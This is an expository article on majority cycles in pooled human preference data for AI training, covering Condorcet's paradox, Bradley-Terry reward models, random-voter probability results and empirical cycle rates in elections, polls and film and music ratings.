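# Annotator disagreement and majority cycles in pooled preference data for AI training

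## Preference data, majorities and cycles

Preference data show which of two or more language model responses to the same prompt people prefer. AI developers use these data to train models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the responses, called annotators, labelers or raters, often disagree, and the usual training method combines their choices into one score for each response.

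Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with this kind of merging since the eighteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet described its best-known problem, Condorcet's paradox, in the 1780s. A majority of voters can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, even though no single voter's preferences form a cycle. If A, B and C are responses to a prompt and the voters are annotators, any scores a developer assigns to the three responses will contradict the majority on at least one pair.

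### How annotators' choices become a trained model

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, became the template for collecting preference data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. The ranking data covered 33,000 prompts.

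Later datasets use other formats, which limit what can be learned from them about majorities. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took two responses to each prompt from different models and asked three to five annotators which was better and by how much (slightly, clearly or a lot). Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gathered 233,319 comparisons in five countries by asking annotators to pick a favourite from up to four responses; for 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set. A favourite among four settles three of the six pairs and leaves the annotator's view of the other three unknown. A cycle needs at least three responses to one prompt and a majority view on every pair among them, so it cannot occur with only two responses per prompt.

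The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual assumption in fitting it is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of log 2, about 0.69, gives odds of two to one in favour of the higher-scoring option. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons.

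The last component is the policy, which is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The developer trains it to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability from one response to the other. A small error in pooling can therefore cause a large error in the finished model.

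Most of this pipeline treats disagreement as error. The standard method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth, and many developers reduce the annotators' shares to a majority label before fitting a model. In MultiPref, a public example, two experts and two crowdworkers judge each pair of responses, and the official label is their majority vote, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotations that agreed best with one another, and dropped a pair if even those three differed too much, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something. These are reasonable ways to get a clean training signal, but measuring how often the annotators' majorities form a cycle requires the judgments from before the cleaning.

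### Pooled preferences, majorities and the three-annotator example

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the pooled preference for A over B is the share of all annotators who prefer A to B. The majority margin is that share minus the share who prefer B to A, so a split of 60% to 40% gives a margin of 0.2, and a tie gives zero. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the other responses to the prompt. A majority cycle is a sequence of responses to the prompt in which a majority prefers each one to the next and the last one to the first. A cycle needs at least three responses, and any three responses to the same prompt are called a triad.

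Three annotators are enough to produce a cycle:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

The margin in every contest is 1/3, which would be a clear result in an election. Each response loses one of its two contests, so there is no Condorcet winner.

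*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through this example with the three camps at any size, and the cycle appears whenever each camp holds less than half the population. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. Once one camp exceeds half, its ranking becomes the majority's and the cycle disappears. People who hold one of the other three possible rankings (A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C) weaken the cycle, because each of these rankings agrees with it on one pair and opposes it on two. If all six rankings have equal support, every pair ties.

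### Inconsistent people, disagreeing people and cyclic majorities

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two annotators chose differently in more than a quarter of comparisons. The agreement rate alone doesn't explain why. The annotators may have wanted different things, or one of them might have answered differently an hour later.

Individual annotators are sometimes inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases in which the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the count was 240 of 673. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and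 100 to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers its help. Because these are ratings rather than choices between pairs, they cannot be used to measure how often a single person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They are still a reason not to assume that every annotator has one fixed ranking.

Disagreement between annotators who are each consistent does not by itself produce a cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. The two groups disagree on every pair, but the majority preferences contain no cycle because they match the larger group's ranking. A cycle among consistent annotators requires rankings that differ in a particular rotating pattern, as in the three-annotator example.

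Writers on preference training sometimes fail to distinguish inconsistency in one person's choices from disagreement between people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, supports a remark about cyclic patterns in "heterogeneous human feedback" partly with a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose experiments concerned inconsistent choices by individuals, not conflicts among them.

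Pooled data cannot distinguish a cycle caused by an inconsistent annotator from one produced by consistent annotators who disagree, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. They cancel out on every pair, so a third annotator who inconsistently picks A over B, B over C, and C over A decides all three. Each of those preferences gets 2/3 of the votes, exactly as it did with the three consistent annotators above. Only a record of each person's choices on all three pairs can separate the two cases. Clearer instructions or a repeated question might correct one annotator's inconsistency, but they would not remove a cycle that comes from real disagreement among consistent annotators.

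### When one score can follow the majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that, for a finite set of responses without ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. This requires only that the response preferred by the majority in each pair get the higher score, by any amount.

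If there is a cycle, no such score can exist. Each response in the cycle would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first, so the first would have to score higher than itself.

Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. A walk can start from any response and move repeatedly to one that a majority prefers to the current one. It can never return to an earlier response, since that would close a cycle, and the set is finite, so the walk must stop at a response to which no majority prefers any other. Without ties, this response is a Condorcet winner. It gets the highest score, and repeating the walk among the remaining responses identifies the one that gets the second-highest score, and so on. A majority prefers each response to all those below it, so the scores agree with the majority on every pair.

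Checking every triad of responses is enough to detect whether there are any cycles, because any cycle, however long, contains a cyclic triad. In a cycle of four or more responses, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and so on back to A. Since there are no ties, a majority also prefers either C to A or A to C. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad. If it prefers A to C, removing B leaves a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cyclic triad. A prompt with ten responses has 120 triads to check.

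If majority votes can tie, checking only triads can miss a cycle. Four annotators with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by three votes to one, but they tie on A against C and on B against D. The result is a cycle of four with no cyclic triad. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of annotators all judge every pair, but they can with four judges per pair, as in MultiPref.

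Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between two scores. These differences cancel around a triad, so the three log-odds must sum to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, apply this condition to the cycle with 2/3 majorities and get 3 log 2, about 2.08, rather than zero. Populations without a cycle can also fail the condition, so a poor Bradley-Terry fit does not show that a cycle exists. In the 60/40 example, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, from which the model predicts that 69% prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

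When there is a cycle, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the annotators judged. If they compare all three pairs of the three-annotator example equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The error hardly shows in the training loss, which averages 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true shares. If nobody compares A with C, the fit puts A first, B log 2 below A, and C log 2 below B. It then predicts that one annotator in five prefers C to A, when two in three do. If the missing comparison is A with B instead, B gets the highest score. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses this dependence on the sampled pairs as an argument against reward models.

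A reward model computes its score from features of the text, so two responses with identical features must get identical scores. Dong and colleagues point out that coarse features can hide a cycle by merging the responses that form it, but this also loses real differences between them. Finer features recover the differences and expose the cycle. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the researchers found that finer features reduced the error from lost differences but increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

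When majority preferences contain no cycle, some score can follow the majority, but the standard method, Bradley-Terry fitting, may not find it. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators, two of whom rank three responses A, B, C and three of whom rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three votes to two. But A has the better average rank (1.6 against 1.8), and a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on every pair will put A first, because it orders responses by Borda score, the average share of annotators who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

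### A cycle with a winner above it

The walk in the proof above also shows that, without ties, a set of responses with no cycle always has a Condorcet winner. The converse is false. Liu and colleagues construct pooled preferences over four responses, here with letters for their numbered responses. Each cell gives the share of annotators who prefer the response in the row to the one in the column:

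| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no score can reproduce all six majority preferences. Yet majorities also prefer D to each of the others, which makes D a Condorcet winner. If a developer wants the model to give the response that majorities favour, that response is D, and the cycle does not matter. It would matter to a developer who needed the whole ranking, for instance to choose between A, B and C after a safety filter had removed D.

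With three responses and no ties, there is a cycle exactly when there is no winner. With four, there can be both a cycle and a winner. Four responses without ties can form a straight ranking, a winner above a cyclic triad, a cyclic triad above a response that loses to all three, or a cycle through all four, which contains two cyclic triads. The last three patterns include a cycle, but only the last two lack a winner.

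The share of triads that are cyclic, the share of prompts with at least one cycle and the share of prompts with no Condorcet winner are therefore different numbers, and a reported "cycle rate" means little unless it is defined as one of them. They can also change at different rates as the number of responses grows. In the random-voter models that Liu and colleagues analyse, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, while the probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly.

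### Pluralistic alignment and what depends on the cycle rate

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making an AI system serve people with differing values, not only their average or majority. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe several ways to pursue it. A model might present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism), follow whichever perspective a user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as some population would (distributional pluralism). Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that any claim of success must specify whose preferences count, because pooled figures can hide differences between groups. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two probabilities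 still matches the pooled figure of 50%.

If cycles are rare in a dataset, a single score can in principle follow the majority on almost every prompt. The argument for modeling groups or individuals separately then depends on how majority rule treats minorities, such as the 40% in the earlier example who lose every comparison. If cycles are common, and especially if many prompts have no Condorcet winner, there is often no majority choice to train toward. The developer must then either adopt a target that tolerates cycles, such as the equilibrium of a game between two policies used in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), or stop pooling the annotators.

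## What random-voter models predict

How often majorities form a cycle depends on the share of people who hold each ranking. Since the 1950s, social choice theorists have assumed a distribution of rankings and calculated the chance that the resulting majorities contain a cycle or leave no Condorcet winner. In their models, each voter draws a ranking at random from that distribution, independently of the others. The standard assumption is impartial culture, which makes every ranking equally likely. Most of the theoretical case that cycles should be common in preference data starts from this assumption.

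### Three responses

Three responses have six possible rankings, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. In one possible cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each majority needs at least two annotators, so the cycle needs at least six agreements across the three pairs. A single ranking can agree with the cycle on at most two pairs, so each annotator must agree on exactly two, and no two annotators can disagree on the same pair. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, from the earlier three-annotator example, satisfy this. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the annotators, and the opposite cycle adds six more combinations. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1/18, about 5.6%.

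The same counting shows that four annotators who each rank the same three responses can never produce a cyclic triad. A strict majority of four is three, so the three pairwise preferences in a cycle would need nine agreements in total. Each ranking can agree with at most two of those preferences, so four rankings give at most eight.

With a large number of annotators, the three majority margins behave like normally distributed random variables centred on zero. They are not independent, because each annotator is consistent. Of the six rankings, only ABC puts A over B and also B over C, only CBA does neither, and the other four do exactly one of the two. This gives the two contests a correlation of (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. The chance that three normal variables with these correlations are all positive is

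1/8 + (3/4π) · arcsin(−1/3) ≈ 0.0439

The opposite cycle is equally likely, so the total is about 8.8%. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) credits Guilbaud with first computing this limit in 1952. The total would be 25% if the three contests were independent coin tosses, so the consistency of individual annotators prevents most cycles.

In large groups, the cycles that remain are made up of near-tied majorities. Harrison-Trainor points out that under impartial culture the winner's lead in votes grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so it shrinks as a share of all annotators. With 1,000 annotators, a typical majority margin is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 33 points for every margin in the three-annotator cycle.

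Liu and colleagues give another figure for three responses, roughly 6%, which is easy to mistake for one of these. They sampled the shares of annotators holding each of the six rankings, with every possible mix equally likely, and found that about 6% of the mixes have cyclic majorities. The exact value is 1/16, or 6.25%, as Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) note in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. In this calculation, a mix in which nearly everyone holds the same ranking counts as much as one in which all six rankings have equal support. The result would be the fraction of actual prompts with a cycle only if prompts produced all mixes equally often, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

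### More responses, fewer winners

The chance of a problem rises quickly with the number of responses. The table gives the chance under impartial culture that there is no Condorcet winner, calculated from the probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collected from earlier work:

| Annotators | 3 responses | 4 responses | 5 responses | 6 responses | 7 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
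| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 29.5% | 34.6% |
| Limit for many | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% |

With ten responses the limit is 48.9%. The lists in this table are no longer than those OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT, so on this assumption the problem would occur even with lists of realistic length. Adding annotators raises the probability slightly, and most of the increase comes with the first few.

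The bottom row follows from a formula that May published in 1971 and that Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) restate in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. For n responses, the limiting chance that a winner exists is

n · (1/√π) ∫ exp(−u²) · (1 − Φ(u))^(n−1) du

where the integral runs over all real numbers and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Here u measures how low the annotators as a whole happen to place one particular response. Given u, that response defeats each of its n − 1 rivals with probability 1 − Φ(u), independently of the others. The factor n is there because any of the responses could be the winner.

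As the number of responses grows, this limit falls to zero. Pittel (2025) proved in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that the same happens when the numbers of annotators and responses grow together, provided the number of annotators is far larger than the fourth power of the number of responses. For ten responses, that would mean far more than 10,000 annotators.

Preference datasets are closer to the opposite situation, with few annotators and possibly many responses. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, settled how fast winners disappear in that case, a question that had been open for about fifty years. For an odd number of annotators 2k − 1 under impartial culture, the chance of a winner among n responses is approximately

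C_k · n^(−(k−1)/k)

where C_k is a constant that depends only on k. For three annotators the chance is about 2.78/√n, for five it falls as n^(−2/3), and for larger panels the exponent approaches −1. The decline for three annotators is slow. They would still have about a 10% chance of agreeing on a winner among 750 responses. The formula is also a poor guide to short lists: for eight responses it gives 98%, when the true chance is 73%.

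### What Liu and colleagues proved

Liu and colleagues applied these results to language models. They also bounded the chance of a cycle anywhere among the responses, which had received less attention than the chance of a winner, and relaxed the impartial culture assumption.

Their result for impartial culture is that with at least three annotators and n ≥ 3 responses,

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

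where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither the number of annotators nor the number of responses. The proof for three annotators is short. Divide the responses into separate triads, with no response in more than one. The annotators' rankings of one triad are independent of their rankings of another, and each triad has a 17/18 chance of not being cyclic. The chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of complete triads. With 30 responses, this guarantees at least a 43% chance of a cycle, and with 159 responses at least 95%. The true chances are higher because the argument ignores all the overlapping triads. For seven responses it guarantees only 10.8%, but the table above shows that 23.9% of such cases have no winner and hence must contain a cycle.

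The more general result uses the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator chooses a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses a second from the rest in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. Equal weights give impartial culture. If all the weights lie between two positive numbers A and B, the same inequality holds, but c₁ and c₂ now depend on A, B and the number of annotators.

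Liu and colleagues also showed that in the Luce model, with m annotators and n responses, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For odd m, this is the same exponent as Sauermann's. For even m, the exponent is −1, because a tie is enough to prevent a response from being a Condorcet winner. The result still holds if few enough annotators have arbitrary rankings, such as one out of five.

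These theorems describe what happens as the number of responses grows without limit, and their guarantees can be very weak for any realistic number. The upper bound on the chance of a winner contains the factor (2B/A)^(2m), which is 64 million for three annotators and weights that differ by up to tenfold.

The paper concludes from the cycle theorems that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. It also argues that even a population with a strong favourite will almost certainly have no Condorcet winner once there are enough responses. Both conclusions depend on whose majorities one counts.

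### A cycle in the panel and a cycle in the population

The responses to a prompt are usually judged by a small panel of annotators, but a developer normally wants to know about the population they come from, such as all the company's annotators or all its users. The majorities in the panel can differ from those in the population. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman study this problem in its own right, asking how likely it is that a result computed from a sample matches the population's majority preferences.

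In the Luce model, the population's preferences have a simple form. Liu and colleagues prove that drawing a ranking from the model is equivalent to giving each response an independent random waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate λi, and ranking the responses from the shortest time to the longest. The chance that i comes before j is then

P(i over j) = λi / (λi + λj)

This exceeds one half exactly when λi is greater than λj, so in every pair a majority of the population prefers the response with the larger weight. If the weights are all different, these majorities rank the responses with no cycle. The formula is also the Bradley-Terry model with the score r(i) = log λi, so a reward model with these scores would reproduce every pooled preference in the population exactly.

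The predicted cycles come from sampling a small number of annotators. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, so that 67% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C and 80% prefers A to C. If three annotators are drawn at random, each has probability 8/21 of holding the ranking ABC, 2/35 of holding BCA and 2/21 of holding CAB. The chance of getting one of each, in any order, is 6 × (8/21) × (2/35) × (2/21), or 1.24%. The opposite cycle has the same probability, so about 2.5% of three-person panels will have a cycle that the population does not have. With 101 annotators, the chance is below 0.1%.

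Next, keep the panel at three and add responses. Take ten triads, each with weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and multiply the weights in successive triads by 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9, which makes all 30 weights different. A hundred triads with multipliers from 1.00 to 1.99 give 300 responses in the same way. Counting only the cycles inside these separate triads gives:

| Responses | Chance of a cycle in a panel of three | Cycles in the population |
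|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | none |
| 30 | at least 22% | none |
| 300 | at least 91% | none |

The longer list gives a small panel more pairs to get wrong. It also creates close contests, because more weights have to fit into the same range. In the set of 30, some neighbouring responses have weights of 4.0 and 4.4, giving a majority of only 52.4%. A panel would need many thousands of annotators to get all such pairs right reliably, but with enough annotators its cycles would disappear.

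This explains a difference between the two cycle theorems. Under impartial culture, the constants hold for panels of any size because every pair is tied in the population, and adding annotators doesn't change that. In the Luce model with unequal weights, no constants could hold for every panel size, because the chance of a cycle in any fixed list of responses goes to zero as the panel grows. For panels of any size except four, the proof for this model guarantees that each triad has at least a (A²/6B²)^m chance of a cycle, a bound that shrinks rapidly as annotators are added.

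Liu and colleagues assume a fixed panel and an unlimited number of responses, on the grounds that a developer has finitely many annotators while a language model can generate any number of responses. But no panel ranks all those responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that annotators typically rank only a few.

The theorems show that no single score is likely to match all the majorities of a small panel that has ranked a very long list. They do not show that reward models cannot represent human preferences. In the Luce model, a score that did match the panel's majorities would reproduce sampling error, and the scores log λi would be better even though they contradict the panel. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from many annotators recovers those scores, up to an added constant, as the data accumulate. The paper proves that when pooled preferences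 follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is a Condorcet winner, and that fully optimised reward-based training and Nash learning from human feedback both converge to it. The two methods therefore have the same target for the population in the Luce model.

If the panel is the whole population, its cycles are real, as in Sauermann's example of friends choosing a holiday rental, where only the friends vote. Annotators are usually a sample of a larger group, so a cycle in the panel is evidence about that group, and a raw count of such cycles needs correcting for noise.

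Populations of annotators could still have majority cycles despite these results. The Luce model rules cycles out by giving everyone the same weights. A population of several groups, each with its own weights, can have cycles, and the three equal camps in the earlier example are an extreme case. The theorems do not establish how common such populations are.

### Why impartial culture is close to the worst case

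Under impartial culture, the population has no majority cycle, but only because every pair of candidates is exactly tied. Chance therefore decides each contest in a sample of any size. Tsetlin and colleagues considered three candidates and any population whose majorities, allowing for ties, do not form a cycle. They showed that the chance of a cycle in a sample goes to zero as the sample grows, unless all three pairs are tied in the population.

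One clear majority preference in the population is enough to prevent a cycle in a large sample. Suppose the population clearly prefers A to B. A large sample will too, so a cycle would also require B to defeat C and C to defeat A. If B at least tied C and C at least tied A in the population, then B would have to at least tie A, which contradicts the assumption. The population must therefore clearly prefer C to B or A to C, and a large sample will reproduce that preference, which rules out the cycle.

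Tsetlin and colleagues proved that impartial culture gives the highest limiting chance of a cycle, the 8.8% above, among populations in which all three pairs are tied. Impartial culture is therefore the worst case for three candidates and large samples among all populations that are not themselves cyclic. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of candidates.

Small departures from impartial culture can completely change the limiting probability of a cycle. In one example from List (2001), *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, one ranking's probability is slightly below 1/6 and another's is above 1/6 by the same amount. The probability of a cycle then goes to zero as the number of voters increases. Other small changes, which favour the rotating pattern of Condorcet's paradox, send it to one. List considers convergence to zero more typical, partly because its conditions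 are less demanding and real votes produce far fewer cycles than impartial culture predicts.

The Mallows model assumes that voters share a tendency towards one reference ranking. Other rankings are less likely the more swaps of neighbouring responses separate them from it. Caizergues and colleagues note that the probability that the top response in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches one as voters are added. They also give a formula for how fast the chance of a wrong winner falls. With three responses, and each swap halving a ranking's probability, it implies that the worst response's chance of winning eventually falls by about 16% with every added voter.

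This protection is weaker for small panels. When the population is nearly tied, the margin in a panel of five typically varies by about 45 percentage points from one panel to another, so a population margin of 10 points makes little difference. Such a panel will produce cycles at close to the impartial-culture rate, and the rate can even be higher. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which just over half hold the ranking ABC and the rest divide equally between CAB and BCA. These are the three camps of the earlier example, but the ABC camp is just large enough to prevent a cycle in the population. A panel of three still has a cycle about 19% of the time, more than three times the impartial-culture rate. As the panel grows, the chance can approach one half before it eventually falls to zero.

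Models closer to political opinion produce a Condorcet winner more often than impartial culture does, though failures can still be common. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), which calls impartial culture highly unrealistic, reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and a spatial model, in which people prefer options near their own position. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% of the time with fifty. Under impartial culture with 15 voters, the rate is already down to 65% with seven alternatives.

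A Condorcet winner can be much less likely in a population whose own preferences are cyclic than under impartial culture. Sauermann found the distribution that makes a winner least likely for any odd number of voters, disproving the voting theorist William Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture was the minimum. The distribution gives probability 1/n to each of the n rotations of a single ranking of n responses. With seven responses and three annotators, there is no winner 61% of the time, compared with 24% under impartial culture. Six in seven people in this population prefer each response to the next one in the cycle, so adding annotators makes a majority cycle more likely.

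## How often cycles appear in elections and surveys

Random-voter models give the chance of a cycle only under an assumption about how common each ranking is. To learn which rankings people hold, researchers have examined ballots, opinion polls and ratings, and for a long time they disagreed about what the evidence showed. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (van Deemen, 2014) reviewed that evidence and concluded that the matter was "still unsettled". The 37 studies available by then covered 265 elections, large and small, and reported 25 instances of the paradox, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because a researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish than one who finds none.

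Examples of cycles in large electorates were especially scarce. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) presented one from a poll of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister and noted that earlier research had produced none.

### National election surveys

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the largest study of national elections so far. It uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which puts the same questions to representative samples of voters after national elections. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with 424,413 respondents, or roughly 1,700 per election.

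Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. They treated equal ratings as indifference and put any party that a respondent had not rated at the bottom of that respondent's ranking. A ranking made from ratings cannot be cyclic, so the study measures only the cycles that come from disagreement between people, not from inconsistent individuals.

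A cycle left one of the 253 elections, Peru's 2011 presidential election, without a Condorcet winner. This happened in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Four other elections had a cycle among parties or candidates below the Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 triads of parties or candidates across all the elections, five (0.06%) were cyclic. Voters with random preferences would have produced about 710 cyclic triads.

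A survey is a sample, so Barbaro and Kurella also checked how easily a different sample could have changed the result. For each election they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original survey and picked at random from its respondents, with repeats allowed. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle that prevented a winner. In eleven others, fewer than 1% of the samples had one. The share was higher in only two elections, at about 18% for Peru's 2011 parliamentary election and about 11% for Iceland's 2003 election. Many Icelandic respondents had given several parties the same rating, and when Barbaro and Kurella added small random amounts to the ratings to break ties, Iceland's share fell to 2%.

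The Peruvian presidential cycle is fragile. About 74% of its bootstrap samples had no cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. For Croatia's 2007 election, weighting instead produced cycles in 11.4% of samples. Replacing missing ratings with each party's median rating made no substantial difference.

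These robustness figures come from the published article. In a working paper from January 2025, Barbaro and Kurella reported the same cycles in the original data but fewer in the bootstrap samples, where only two parliamentary elections showed any. The revision makes the result slightly less clear-cut but doesn't change the conclusion. If the 212 parliamentary elections were a random sample, a true cycle rate of up to about 1.4% would still be compatible with finding none.

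### Ranked ballots and online polls

In some elections voters rank the candidates themselves, so nobody has to infer a ranking from ratings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, proposed a new voting method and tested it on four collections of ranked ballots, which shows how often each collection has a Condorcet winner:

| Collection | Elections or polls | Average options | Average ballots | No Condorcet winner |
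|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | none |
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.37% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.31% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.38% |

The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a winner. Of the 538 elections in the US collection, 510 were for public office and 28 were for officers of the American Psychological Association.

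Both of the US exceptions are cycles. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the margins were 557, 299 and 46 votes. The margins come from counts of every ballot, so sampling error cannot explain the cycles. But the Minneapolis cycle would have disappeared if eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, and 24 such changes could have removed the Oakland cycle.

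Approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, contain less information than rankings. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructs rankings that could have produced the ballots in seven real elections and finds no majority cycle in six of those elections.

By contrast, more than a quarter of the online polls have no Condorcet winner. These polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website where any group can rank a list of options. A poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie or a cycle, and Todd and Volić do not separate the two. In small groups, ties can be the more common cause. When four people each rank three options at random, a cycle is impossible, but ties leave no Condorcet winner in five cases out of nine.

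How CIVS prepares the data probably adds to the problem. According to CIVS's *Conditions of data release*, the collection includes polls with as few as three voters, and the service randomly removes around 10% of ballots to protect privacy. Removing one ballot from a poll with an odd number of voters can create ties absent from the original result.

Small electorates also account for most of the cycles. In an earlier set of 10,354 polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Larger polls may also cover different subjects, so electorate size may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the 26% shortfall in the full collection is weak evidence of how often a large population would have cyclic majorities on the same questions.

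### Films, music and rankings by indicator

Voters choose between parties with known positions. Ratings of films and music show how often cycles appear when people judge things that have no obvious place on a political scale.

Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, built elections from the ratings that Netflix users gave to films on a scale of one to five. They searched for sets of three films to which at least 350 users had given three different ratings, and found about 14 million. They extended these to about 11 million sets of four. They had divided the films into ten groups, and a cycle through all four films occurred in no more than 0.11% of elections in any group. Other kinds of cycle, such as one among three films that all lost to the fourth, also stayed under 0.4%.

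In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen looked for Condorcet winners in elections based on Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists. Of 61,566 elections with seven artists and at least 60,000 voters each, 70 (0.11%) had no Condorcet winner, compared with 35.7% for random voters.

Both studies have weaknesses as estimates of a general rate. Mattei and colleagues counted only users who gave every film in a set a different rating, and they warn that this selects films that many people have a definite preference about. Hansen's elections all draw on the 500 artists with the most ratings, so many elections must share several artists, and there are far fewer independent cases than elections. Neither weakness seems large enough to hide a cycle rate anywhere near the random-voter figures.

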